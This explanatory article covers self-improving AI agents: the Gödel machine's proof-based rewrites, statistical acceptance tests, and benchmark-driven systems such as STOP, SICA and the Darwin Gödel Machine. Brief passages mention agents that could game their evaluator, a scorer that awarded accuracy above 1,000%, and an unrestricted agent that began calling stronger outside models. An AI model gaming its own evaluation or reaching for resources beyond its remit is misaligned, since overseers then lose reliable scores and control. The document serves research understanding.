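# Self-improving AI agents that rewrite their own code, and why they depend on tasks whose results can be checked

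## What it means for an agent to improve itself

A self-improving AI agent is a program that edits its own code, tries the edited version on a set of tasks, and keeps the edit if the results support it. The agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, and most work so far changes the software. The idea is much older than these systems. In 1965 Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than people at every such activity "could design even better machines". He called the result an intelligence explosion. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) links today's expectations about AI research to that passage. Good gave no algorithm. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dates the first concrete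 ones to a 1987 framework by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who is a co-author of the survey.

### The parts of the system

A foundation model is a large pretrained model, such as a language model, that receives text and returns text or code. On its own it cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The agent code adds prompts, tools that the model can call, a memory that outlasts a single call, and a workflow that fixes the order of the steps. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and Σ is the agent code, which they call the scaffold and others call the harness. A model is "frozen" when θ stays the same. The pair excludes the temporary state of a task in progress, such as a half-finished plan. That state can alter the agent's next action, but it normally disappears with the task, and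 changing it does not count as self-improvement.

An agent can modify itself with very simple tools. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests an agent's edits to itself on coding problems. The system's first agent had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. These are enough for self-modification, meaning an edit that an agent makes to its own agent code and keeps for later use, because that code is a folder of files like any other.

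A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a method of scoring. Each task in Polyglot, a coding benchmark, consists of a code repository and a written instruction. The agent edits the files, and the task counts as solved if the edited code passes every test in a prepared suite. The evaluator is the procedure that produces the score. For other kinds of task, it might be a simulator, a set of stored human decisions or a judge. Many systems also keep an archive of earlier versions and their scores, from which new versions can branch.

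### The loop

Call the current version of the agent a and the task set T. The agent reads its own code and the logs of its earlier attempts, settles on a change, and writes that change into a copy of itself:

a′ = Modify(a)

The evaluator then runs the copy on the tasks and returns a score:

s′ = Evaluate(a′, T)

Finally, a rule determines whether to keep a′. Suppose an agent solves 11 of 50 tasks, and its logs show it repeatedly damaging long files because its editing tool can only overwrite a whole file. It writes a tool that replaces single lines. The new version solves 14 of the 50 tasks and meets the rule, so the next round starts from that version.

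The simplest rule keeps a′ if s′ is higher than the old score and otherwise goes back to a. Systems with an archive tend to discard fewer versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps any version that runs and can still edit a codebase, even one that scores worse than its parent, and uses the scores mainly to decide how often to choose each version as a parent.

Researchers call the part of the system that solves the assigned tasks the task agent, and the part that changes agents and produces new versions the meta agent. One program can do both jobs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, whose agents can also rewrite their own meta agent, use a fuller notation that shows who does what:

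a′ = a.Modify(a, A)

The a before the dot is the program that does the editing, the a inside the brackets is the program whose code it edits, and A is the archive, which the editor may consult. In a self-modifying system, both a's are the same program.

### When a change counts

Not every edit is an improvement, and much of what an agent edits is not itself. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods, set four conditions:

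- The update changes an identifiable part of the agent, as opposed to the software the agent is working on.
- The system generates the update from coding experience, such as test results or records of its own attempts.
- The agent retains the update and uses it in later work. Storage alone is not enough.
- Reuse makes later work more capable, more reliable or more efficient, in a comparison with the old agent under comparable conditions.

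The fourth condition has a compact form. Let q be a task drawn from the range in which the update is supposed to help, B a budget that both versions share, and s(a, q; B) the score of version a on that task. In the notation used above, the expected gain is

Δ = E[ s(a′, q; B) − s(a, q; B) ]

where E denotes the average over tasks and over the randomness of the runs. The update is an improvement, within that range and budget, if Δ is greater than zero. The shared budget matters because an agent with more attempts will usually solve more tasks without being a better agent. An edit to the agent's own code can meet the first three conditions and still make the agent worse, in which case it is a self-modification and no improvement.

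These conditions separate self-improvement from several similar activities. In self-correction, for example, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. Self-Refine, a well-known self-correction method, can fix broken code, but the agent starts the next task unchanged. Zhou and colleagues class the method as task solving because the revision goes into the answer.

Definitions differ on whether training a model's weights counts as self-improvement. Both surveys count it when the training data comes from the agent's own attempts; 14 of the 108 methods in Zhou and colleagues' collection mainly change weights, while the other 94 change the agent code. Ren and colleagues call training indirect because the agent produces the examples but a separate optimisation procedure makes the change, whereas an agent that edits its own prompts or tools makes the change directly. Self-play programs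 reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through indirect improvement, using a learning algorithm that people designed and that never changed. Under the narrower definition, in which an agent must rewrite its own code, training by a fixed method does not count, but an agent that rewrote its own training script would qualify. Zhang, Hu and colleagues envisage such an agent but did not try it because training a foundation model takes so much computation.

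AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, runs a loop that looks almost the same as the one above. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a population of programs, each a possible solution to a given problem, which a language model varies and automated evaluators score. What differs is the thing under revision. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states the goal of such systems as finding

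p\* = argmax V(p)

that is, the program p with the highest value under the evaluator V. This p might be a scheduling rule for a data centre or a method of multiplying matrices. It is not the program that runs AlphaEvolve, so the search fails the first condition. One application sits near the border: AlphaEvolve has also made the training of language models more efficient, and it relies on language models itself. If people used the faster procedure to train its next model, AlphaEvolve would benefit from its own work, but only because they had carried the result back.

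The nearest neighbour is the Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), because there the product is an agent. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, describe the field as a search with three components: a space of possible agents, an algorithm for exploring it, and an evaluation function. Their own algorithm, Meta Agent Search, gives a language model a small framework of under 100 lines and an archive that can start with known designs. The meta agent describes an idea for a new agent, programs it, and revises the design twice to make sure it is new. It then runs the agent on validation tasks, with up to five rounds of repair if the code fails, and the agent goes into the archive with its score. In an experiment on visual puzzles the search ran for 25 rounds and found steadily better agents. The program that wrote the last of them was the same one that wrote the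 first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues express the difference by changing a single symbol:

a′ = a⁰.Modify(a, A)

In ADAS, the editor is always the initial agent, a⁰, however good the agents it designs become. The process still somewhat resembles self-improvement, because the meta agent reads an archive that grows during the search. Its later proposals can build on earlier ones much as an agent's work can build on its memory, which Zhou and colleagues treat as part of the agent. But ADAS does not revise the code that does the designing.

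### Three cases

When a coding agent fixes a bug in a user's repository and the tests pass, the user's software has improved but the agent has not, so this does not count as self-improvement. It could begin to count if the agent also saved a lesson from the repair, used it on later bugs and did measurably better as a result. Saved lessons do not always improve performance. Zhou and colleagues cite CTIM-Rover, which added memories of earlier tasks to an existing repair agent and did not outperform the original. CTIM-Rover's developers named distracting memories as one cause.

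In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent rewrote its own file-editing tool. The initial tool could only show or replace entire files, while a later version could show chosen lines and replace a chosen piece of text. This change counts as self-modification because the tool is part of the agent's code, the proposal came from the agent's records of its own attempts, and the agent uses the new tool in later tasks. It counts as self-improvement once a fair comparison shows a gain. Even a tool that looks sensible may not bring one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that whether a tool helps depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and that a testing tool suited to one setup may confuse the agent in another.

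In the last case, the agent rewrites the routine that chooses its next change. Suppose the old routine looked only at the most recent failed task, and the new one compares failures across many versions. This also counts as self-improvement, since the routine is part of the agent and shapes its later changes. But the task agent is unchanged, so the benchmark score may stay the same. If the new routine is better, the evidence will appear in the versions it later produces, and a rule that keeps only immediate gains would discard the routine before then.

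### Improving at a task and improving at improving

The rewritten routine changes how well the system produces better agents, which is a different ability from solving tasks. Task scores can rise for many rounds while the ability to produce better agents stays the same, as happened over the 25 rounds of Meta Agent Search. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey not yet peer reviewed, that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. They ask separately whether task performance rose, whether the system retained the new capability, and whether its procedure for making updates improved.

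Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose a way to measure the last of these, which they call improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent starts with one task agent and produces up to k new ones. The researchers select the new agent with the best validation score, and imp@k is its test score minus the starting agent's. They keep the meta agent fixed during the measurement so that changes to it cannot affect the result. If two meta agents start from the same task agent with a score of 0.20, and after 50 attempts one has reached 0.25 and the other 0.45, their imp@50 values are 0.05 and 0.25. The second is better at improving task agents, regardless of how well it would do the tasks itself.

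Some edits help a coding agent both solve tasks and modify itself, because self-modification is also a coding task. For example, the agent uses the same editing tool on a user's files and on its own, so a better tool may improve its work on both.

### What "self" covers

In most of these experiments the model is frozen, and people choose the tasks, write the evaluator and set the budget, so critics can fairly ask how much of the improvement belongs to the system. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He argues that every such loop relies on a signal that stands in for human judgement, and that the improvement depends on how good that substitute is for the particular task. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, from the early 1980s, is a precedent. It stored its own rules of thumb as objects that it could modify and test, so it seemed to improve itself. But Ren and colleagues,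 citing Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism, report that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

Researchers who build self-modifying agents define the "self" by specifying what the agent can edit. For Zhang, Hu and colleagues, it is the agent's own code. It excludes the procedure that maintains the archive and selects parents, and they concede that the underlying model's capabilities limit the whole system. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use a broader definition that includes the meta agent, with its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. They exclude the evaluator, the task data, the foundation model, the budget and, in their main experiments, parent selection. They do this for safety, to keep runs comparable, and because an agent with access to its evaluator might game the score. They add that every implemented system has some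 fixed boundary, if only its hardware and its objective. The extreme case is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that can revise every component, including the part that searches for proofs, but must prove a change beneficial before making it.

This answer holds up as a definition, since no machine yet built would qualify if "self" had to mean everything. The useful question about a given system is which parts it can change. Salvaggio's objection survives in another form, because the fixed parts limit what the loop can achieve. If the model is frozen, new agent code can organise its work better or give it better tools, but cannot change its weights. If the evaluator is fixed, the loop can select only for qualities that its score measures, so someone has to have found a score that measures the right ones. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve's users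 describe the problem in words and supply a starting program and a scoring function that the system cannot modify. Even then, the search can get stuck in loops where the score creeps up by chance without real progress.

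## Proof as the test of a self-modification

A score can rise by chance, so keeping every version with a higher score will sometimes preserve a useless or harmful edit. The Gödel machine follows a much stricter rule and rewrites its code only after proving, from axioms, that the rewrite is worth running. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presented the design, which was inspired by the logician Kurt Gödel's self-referential formulas of 1931 and is named after him. The paper contains a specification and theorems but no experiments.

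### The solver and the proof searcher

The machine starts with a program p that has two parts. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher runs alongside it and produces candidate rewrites, called switchprogs, each paired with a proof about it. Once the proof searcher completes a proof of the required kind, it hands control to the switchprog, which may replace any part of p, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

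The proofs start from axioms stored in p itself. Besides the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, these describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one time step to the next
- the initial contents of the memory, including the text of p
- the environment, as far as anyone knows how it responds to the machine's outputs
- costs and rewards, such as the time an instruction takes or the penalty when a robot hits an obstacle
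- the utility function, which expresses the overall goal as a number to maximise

Storing a description of p inside p creates no vicious circle, since a program can contain a routine that prints its own text. A typical utility function is the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the memory, Env the state of the environment, r(t) the reward at time t, T the end of the machine's life and μ the probability distribution that governs the environment. If μ is unknown, the axioms give a set M of distributions that contains it.

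The searcher's goal is a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(run the switchprog at time t₁) > u(keep running p at time t₁)

The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching programs take time. The searcher can change a proof only through six fixed instructions, none of which can insert an invalid line. They include adding an axiom and applying a rule of inference to two earlier lines.

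### The optimality argument

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, in the sense that running it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another.

1. The utility function assigns a value to each possible future of the machine, and this value takes account of time spent on computation and proof search.
2. The axioms are consistent, so no proof from them contradicts another.
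3. The machine runs a switchprog only after proving the target theorem for it.
4. "Keep running p" includes continuing the search and running any better switchprog that the search later finds.
5. The utility of keeping p therefore already includes every later alternative that the unchanged searcher would reach.
6. So if switching now has higher utility than keeping p, it also has higher utility than waiting for those alternatives.

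The fourth step stops the machine from being greedy. Suppose p would earn 90 units of reward over the rest of its life if it never changed. A rewrite available today would raise that to 95 but delete the proof searcher. If the searcher kept running, it would find another rewrite tomorrow that brings the total to 99. A rule that compared the first rewrite with the present program would accept it. The target theorem compares the first rewrite with continuing the search, 95 against 99, so it is false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. For the same reason, a proof that justifies the first self-change must cover the later changes that follow from it.

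The second premise is too weak to guarantee results in the real world, because axioms can be consistent and still false. If one axiom were that a network connection never fails, the machine could validly prove that a rewrite is beneficial even though it would break at the first outage. The word "globally" also has a limited meaning, because the comparison excludes better programs that the initial searcher would never reach or would reach too late. Schmidhuber accepts this, describing the chosen rewrite as the best relative to the available resources and the initial search strategy.

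### What the machine needs in order to prove a benefit

The utility function has to be a formula, which is easy to write for some problems. If the task is to find a short route through a network before a deadline, for example, the reward can be 1 divided by the length of the best route found. The machine may adopt a new utility function only if it can prove that the change is worthwhile by the current one. This rule stops the machine from awarding itself imaginary rewards, but it also preserves any mistake that the designers made in the original formula.

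The environment axioms need not predict every event. The set M could contain every distribution that a computer can calculate, or only a few simple ones. A broader M is more likely to include the real environment, but fewer rewrites can be proved beneficial under it. Schmidhuber answers the objection that formal proof has no place in an uncertain world by arguing that proofs can concern expected values, as many published proofs about learning algorithms already do. This is a good answer, but it leaves open where suitable axioms for a given environment would come from.

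Even with true axioms, it may be impossible to prove that a rewrite would help. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber concludes that his own machine must ignore some helpful rewrites because it cannot prove that they would help. Unlimited computing power does not remove this limit. One can even construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove any target theorem. Incompleteness makes the machine miss good rewrites without making it accept bad ones.

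Schmidhuber thinks this is no cause for worry, because people cannot do much without a proof either. That comparison is fair if the task is to find proofs. But engineers routinely install changes based on tests, and a machine that waits for proof misses improvements that engineers would make.

Finally, the searcher has to find the proof within the machine's lifetime. It tries programs that write proofs and divides its time among them by probability. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of length l can start with probability K⁻ˡ. If that program needs f steps to produce the proof, the search may take on the order of f × Kˡ steps. With 10 instructions and a program 30 instructions long, the multiplier Kˡ is 10³⁰. The multiplier does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, so the search is still optimal up to a constant factor. A self-rewrite could reduce the multiplier,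 but the original searcher would first have to find the proof that justifies the rewrite.

Some proofs should be short. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. Its benefit over a long life may clearly outweigh the time needed to install it, and the machine can prove this without calculating exact utilities. He leaves open which useful theorems a practical machine should receive as extra axioms so that it does not have to prove them.

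### Adding a code-search tool

An agent built on a frozen language model might look for code by opening files one at a time, then propose a new tool that returns every line in the repository containing a given word. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues argue that, without restrictive assumptions about the system, nobody can in practice prove that such a change is beneficial, and they use code search as one of their examples.

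A proof can show that the tool always finishes, misses no matching line, and is faster than opening every file. But the target theorem is about the agent's future reward, which also depends on how the model uses the tool. The model might never call it. It might search for a common word and fill its limited context with irrelevant lines, or rely on the matching lines without reading the code around them. These habits come from training, and no short list of axioms describes them.

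In principle, the axioms could include all the model's weights, since a frozen model is a function that a computer can calculate. If the list of tasks and the randomness were also fixed, the complete record of the agent attempting every task with and without the tool would be a proof. The Gödel machine has an instruction for turning observed memory contents into theorems, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. But producing this proof amounts to running a benchmark, and it establishes nothing about tasks that users have yet to set. For those, the machine would need an axiom about which tasks will come and a general argument about how the model behaves on them. Even that would not be enough, because the target theorem states that adding the tool now is better than waiting for any other rewrite.

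Zhang and colleagues make a practical claim and support it with examples, not a formal impossibility theorem. Their claim still allows for proofs of some edits. If the utility function rewards speed, for example, a faster routine with identical output may be a provable improvement. The argument is convincing for edits to prompts, tools and workflow, because these work through the model's behaviour. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore accepts benchmark results in place of proof.

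### The success-story algorithm

When an agent changes how it learns, the full effect of the change includes everything the agent later learns because of it, so a complete test would take the rest of the agent's life. Schmidhuber gives this as a reason to prefer proof. An earlier method, the success-story algorithm, relies on the evidence gathered so far and can later reverse any decision.

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) applies the success-story algorithm to an agent whose policy, the part that determines its actions, can include its own method of learning. Before each change, the agent saves the old settings on a stack. From time to time, it compares the reward per unit of time since the latest surviving block of changes began with the rate since the previous block began.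 If the rate since the latest block is not higher, the agent restores the older settings and repeats the test on the previous block.

Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂, …, t_V be the times at which the surviving blocks began, oldest first. After each check, the following holds:

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(t_V)]/(t − t_V)

For example, suppose an agent has earned 100 points by time 100, when it makes change A. It has 300 points by time 200, when it makes change B, and 450 points by time 300, when it runs a check. The rate since B is 150/100 = 1.5 points per step, which is lower than the rate since A, 350/200 = 1.75, so the agent undoes B. The rate since A is higher than the lifetime rate, 450/300 = 1.5, so the agent keeps A.

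A gets credit for all the reward after time 100, including any gained through later changes, so the method can detect a change that helped only by setting up later ones. This makes it suitable for changes to the learning method itself. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) adds that the agent can learn to delay a check until it has collected reliable statistics.

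The guarantee covers only the past. Each surviving block marks the start of a period with a higher average reward, measured up to the latest check. An agent that undoes every change also satisfies the guarantee. Schmidhuber and colleagues assume that changes that have survived so far will remain useful, but they don't promise the best possible policy or any particular speed of improvement. They also point out that the agent has only one life, so it observes what follows each change only once. A single observation can't separate the effect of the change from luck or from tasks becoming easier.

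### Acceptance at a stated confidence

A statistical test can reduce both problems by comparing the old and new versions on the same tasks. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof of benefit with such a test. They credit as a precedent a 2021 study by Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon of rules for approving updates to medical software. Such software can slowly decline if each new version only has to be not much worse than the last.

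Any search method can propose the candidate. The system then freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the permitted probability of error, and only afterwards draws new tasks and runs both versions on them. It adopts the candidate if the results pass the test at the chosen error level, and otherwise keeps the current version. Every attempt uses up part of a lifetime error budget δ, whether or not it succeeds. One possible allowance for attempt k is

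αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With δ = 0.05, the first three allowances are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042, and the sum of all the allowances never exceeds 0.05. Without this limit, the chance of accepting a useless change grows with each test. If an agent tested 40 useless changes independently, each with a 5% chance of passing, it would accept at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

Wu and colleagues prove that, if each test is valid, the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most δ. The proof adds up the error probabilities, so it does not require the attempts to be independent. If the objective also stays the same and only accepted candidates alter the system, the system's true expected score never falls, with probability at least 1 − δ. These results do not guarantee that the system will find or accept an improvement.

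These results assume that the agent cannot change the evaluator, the confirmation data, the test or the record of the error budget. A Gödel machine has no such protected software. Its target theorem also covers the machine's whole future, whereas the statistical test compares two versions on one stated measure.

Small improvements can require a great deal of evidence. For scores between 0 and 1 and a true gain of μ, one simple test accepts the change with probability at least 1 − β if the number of paired results n satisfies

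n > (2/μ²) × [√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β)]²

In the earlier example, the number of solved tasks rose from 11 to 14 out of 50, a gain of six percentage points. For an 80% chance of accepting a gain of that size, about 5,650 paired results are enough at the first attempt and about 9,080 at the tenth. More efficient tests may need fewer, but a benchmark of 50 tasks is far too small for this test.

The experiments confirm the trade-off. In one, Wu and colleagues let a program adjust how finely it divided an interval when estimating integrals, over 2,000 simulated runs of 40 proposals each. When the program adopted any change that did better on eight sampled tasks, it accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The statistical rule accepted none and ended with a slightly higher success rate, 77.7% against 75.8%, but needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test on each proposal,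 without a lifetime budget, did just as well with fewer evaluations. With a stricter accuracy target, even the eight-task check accepted no harmful changes.

A second simulation included many proposals with small real gains. The budget reduced the share of runs with a mistaken acceptance from about 4% to 0.15%, but it also reduced the average number of beneficial changes accepted per run from about 1.3 to 0.3. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that had no effect, not harmful ones. An agent that can easily reverse a useless edit might therefore do better without the budget.

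Wu and colleagues count only one of their tests with real training as certified. In that test, the rule accepted one change to an image classifier and rejected the next. The first change, a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by about 12 points. The second had looked 0.4 points better on development data, but the gain disappeared on the confirmation data. None of these experiments involved a language-model agent that edits its own code. Wu and colleagues also describe a later system called SEA, which uses their error budget within a broader agent design. SEA's developer does not prove that the combined system is safe.

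A statistical guarantee also permits mistakes on particular tasks. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) studied programs that learn a rule from a teacher and must decide when to stop asking. In one setting where unusual inputs were rare, a statistical rule that allowed 2% error let the program stop in about 91% of trials, with an average error of about 0.3%. A rule that required certainty about every input, based only on the examples that happened to arrive, let it stop in about 5% of trials. Many of the programs that stopped under the statistical rule could still be wrong on rare inputs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no error budget can fix a badly specified objective.

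## Experiment in place of proof

Most self-modifying agents built on language models accept changes based on a benchmark score, which is weaker evidence than a proof or a controlled statistical test. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Three earlier systems also replaced proof with measurement, and they differ from the DGM mainly in what happens to a version that scores badly.

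### Three earlier systems

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, starts with an "improver". This is a short program that takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for several better versions of the code, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is itself a piece of code, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran it on itself. If L is the frozen model, round t produces a new improver

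Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

where û scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it finds for ordinary programming problems. GPT-4's rewrites drew on standard search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. One rewritten improver, developed on a single problem, also did better than the original on five others. For 3SAT, in which a program must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, the original improver's solutions scored 21.2% and the new one's 75.1%.

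STOP keeps only the current improver, so a damaged improver has to write its own replacement. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell over successive rounds. The scoring function also failed in an early experiment, when a program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape and received an accuracy of more than 1,000%.

STOP's improver is a separate program from the solutions it works on. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines the two roles in one agent that reads and replaces its own code while it is running. At each step the model can inspect the code, test the current version, change it or start another round. The code it can change includes the procedure for making these choices. On MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, the agent scored 64.2%, against 53.4% for Meta Agent Search, with GPT-3.5 answering the questions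 in both cases. A version without restrictions reached 90.6%, mainly because it began calling stronger models such as GPT-4o.

Yin and colleagues also ran 100 trials on MGSM to see how reliable the process was. Performance dropped at some point in 92 trials, but only 14 ended below the starting agent. Four stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement routine. Temporary losses were therefore a normal part of a successful run, and a system that rejected every change that lowered performance could miss later gains.

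The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) is the closest to the DGM and came out a month before it. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, gave it an archive of earlier versions, but in every round the best version so far writes the next one. "Best" means the highest value of

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

so a cheap, fast agent can beat a slightly more accurate one. An agent that runs out of time on a task gets half the value.

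SICA's main test was SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of an issue, and returns a patch (a set of changes to the code). The evaluator then checks that the issue's tests, which failed before, now pass, and that other tests still pass. Many experiments use a subset called SWE-bench Verified. According to *UTBoost* (2025), 93 professional developers reviewed tasks for clear descriptions and suitable tests, and OpenAI released 500 that they found free of problems.

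On 50 of these tasks, SICA's success rate rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. The rate fell from 44% to 27% in round 13, then peaked at 53% in round 14. A bad round does not carry over to the next because SICA always returns to its best version. Robeyns and colleagues caution that their five-minute time limit probably lowered the initial score, and that much of the early gain came from faster file editing.

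Robeyns and colleagues also report two weaknesses. Early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, tended to produce further variations on it. The second weakness, which they call saturation, appeared on tasks the frozen model already did well. On competition maths and graduate-level science questions, rewriting the agent code brought little improvement. The agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, which scored 87% and 79% on the two benchmarks by itself. The whole agent averaged 76%. They suspect that the extra reasoning steps in the agent code interrupted the model's own reasoning.

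### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM starts with a deliberately simple agent and repeats the following steps:

1. The outer program draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the records of a task that the parent failed. The records include the parent's log, its patch, the official tests and the test results.
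3. o1 lists possible improvements, chooses one and describes it as if it were an issue on GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code. Its instructions require a general improvement that does not depend on any one project.
4. The parent works on this issue in a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
5. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. The system discards it if it fails to run or can no longer edit a codebase.
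6. A surviving child attempts more tasks and enters the archive, whatever its score.

Describing the improvement as an issue makes self-modification the same kind of work as a SWE-bench task. This is central to the design because Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at editing itself. If they are right, one score can measure both abilities.

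Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, edited the agents' code in all the main experiments. It also attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini attempted the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. Every agent ran in an isolated environment with a strict time limit, which is a sensible precaution when a system executes code nobody has reviewed.

### Choosing a parent

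Each agent i in the archive has a score αᵢ between 0 and 1, and nᵢ children that can still edit code. The system converts these numbers into a weight wᵢ and then into a probability pᵢ:

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(αᵢ − α₀)))

hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

wᵢ = sᵢ × hᵢ

pᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Zhang and colleagues set λ = 10 and α₀ = 0.5. As the score rises, sᵢ rises too, most steeply around 50%. The value of hᵢ falls from 1 to 1/2 with the first working child, to 1/3 with the second, and so on. An agent with a perfect score is excluded from the draw because it has no failures to learn from.

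An archive might hold two agents. Agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, while agent B solves 30% and has none.

| | Score | Working children | s | h | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 46% |
| Agent B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.119 | 1.00 | 0.119 | 54% |

The weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent. If A had no children either, its probability would be 81%. The search therefore concentrates on a strong new agent at first, then shifts to others as that agent has more children. Every agent with an imperfect score keeps a probability above zero, so the search can return to any of them.

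The formula uses the number of an agent's working children but not how well they perform. If an edit makes an agent better at producing good descendants without raising its own score, the agent gets no extra weight. It stays in the archive, where the random draw may still select it.

### Scoring in stages

Scoring is expensive. On SWE-bench, 60 tasks cost about $350 in model fees, or nearly $6 each. At that rate, running 80 agents on all 500 tasks would have cost more than $230,000. The DGM therefore spends little on agents that look weak:

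- Every child attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit a codebase.
- A child that passes this check attempts 50 more, for a total of 60.
- A child that solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts a further 140, for a total of 200.

Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold as a rule of thumb after seeing how much scores varied in preliminary runs. For Polyglot they used a shorter sequence, in which a child that solves more than 40% of the first 10 tasks goes on to a set of 50.

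Even with this saving, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Polyglot was far cheaper, at about $5 for 60 tasks, because its tasks are simpler and o3-mini costs less to use. The cost of a search depends heavily on the cost of checking each version.

### What 80 iterations produced

The starting agent solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench tasks. After 80 iterations, the best agent in the archive solved 50.0% with the same model. On the 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on all of Polyglot and found a smaller rise, from 14.2% to 30.7%. This smaller rise is the better estimate, because the search had used the 50 tasks to choose which agents to modify.

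These scores are now out of date. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that the best systems passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025, and newer models have replaced those that the DGM used. The DGM's final score was not a record even in early 2025. OpenHands, an open-source agent that people had designed around the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. On SWE-bench, the DGM's search started with a very simple agent and, without human engineering, roughly matched what engineers had already achieved with that model. On Polyglot, the DGM's agent clearly outscored Aider, whose developers had used the benchmark to test it during development.

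The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had acquired these changes:

- The agent rejects a patch that is empty or alters only test files, and tries again.
- The file tool works on chosen lines and pieces of text. It refuses a replacement if the text appears more than once in the file.
- When a conversation becomes too long for the model, the agent summarises the older messages and keeps the last two.
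- The agent makes up to three attempts at a task, runs the project's existing tests on each patch, and selects the best.
- Each new attempt includes the earlier patches and their test results. A model compares the patches only if several tie for the best test score.

A competent engineer might have made any of these changes, which give the model better tools, catch obvious mistakes and let it try more than once. Repeated attempts also use more computation, which may account for part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

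Two ancestors of the best agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, where several of the researchers worked, credits some low-scoring ancestors with features that later led to large gains. The agents were tested on so few tasks that chance could account for part of each drop. Either way, a rule that accepted only higher scores would have ended this line at iteration 4.

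### What the archive adds

The usual alternative to an archive is hill climbing, which always continues from the current best version. It works if every useful change brings an immediate gain, but it misses improvements that need two edits when the first lowers the score by itself. For example, an agent scoring 30% might add a text-replacement tool that the model often misuses, and its score might fall to 25%. A later edit could add clear error messages that help the model correct its mistakes within each task, raising the score to 40%, but hill climbing would have discarded the tool before that edit.

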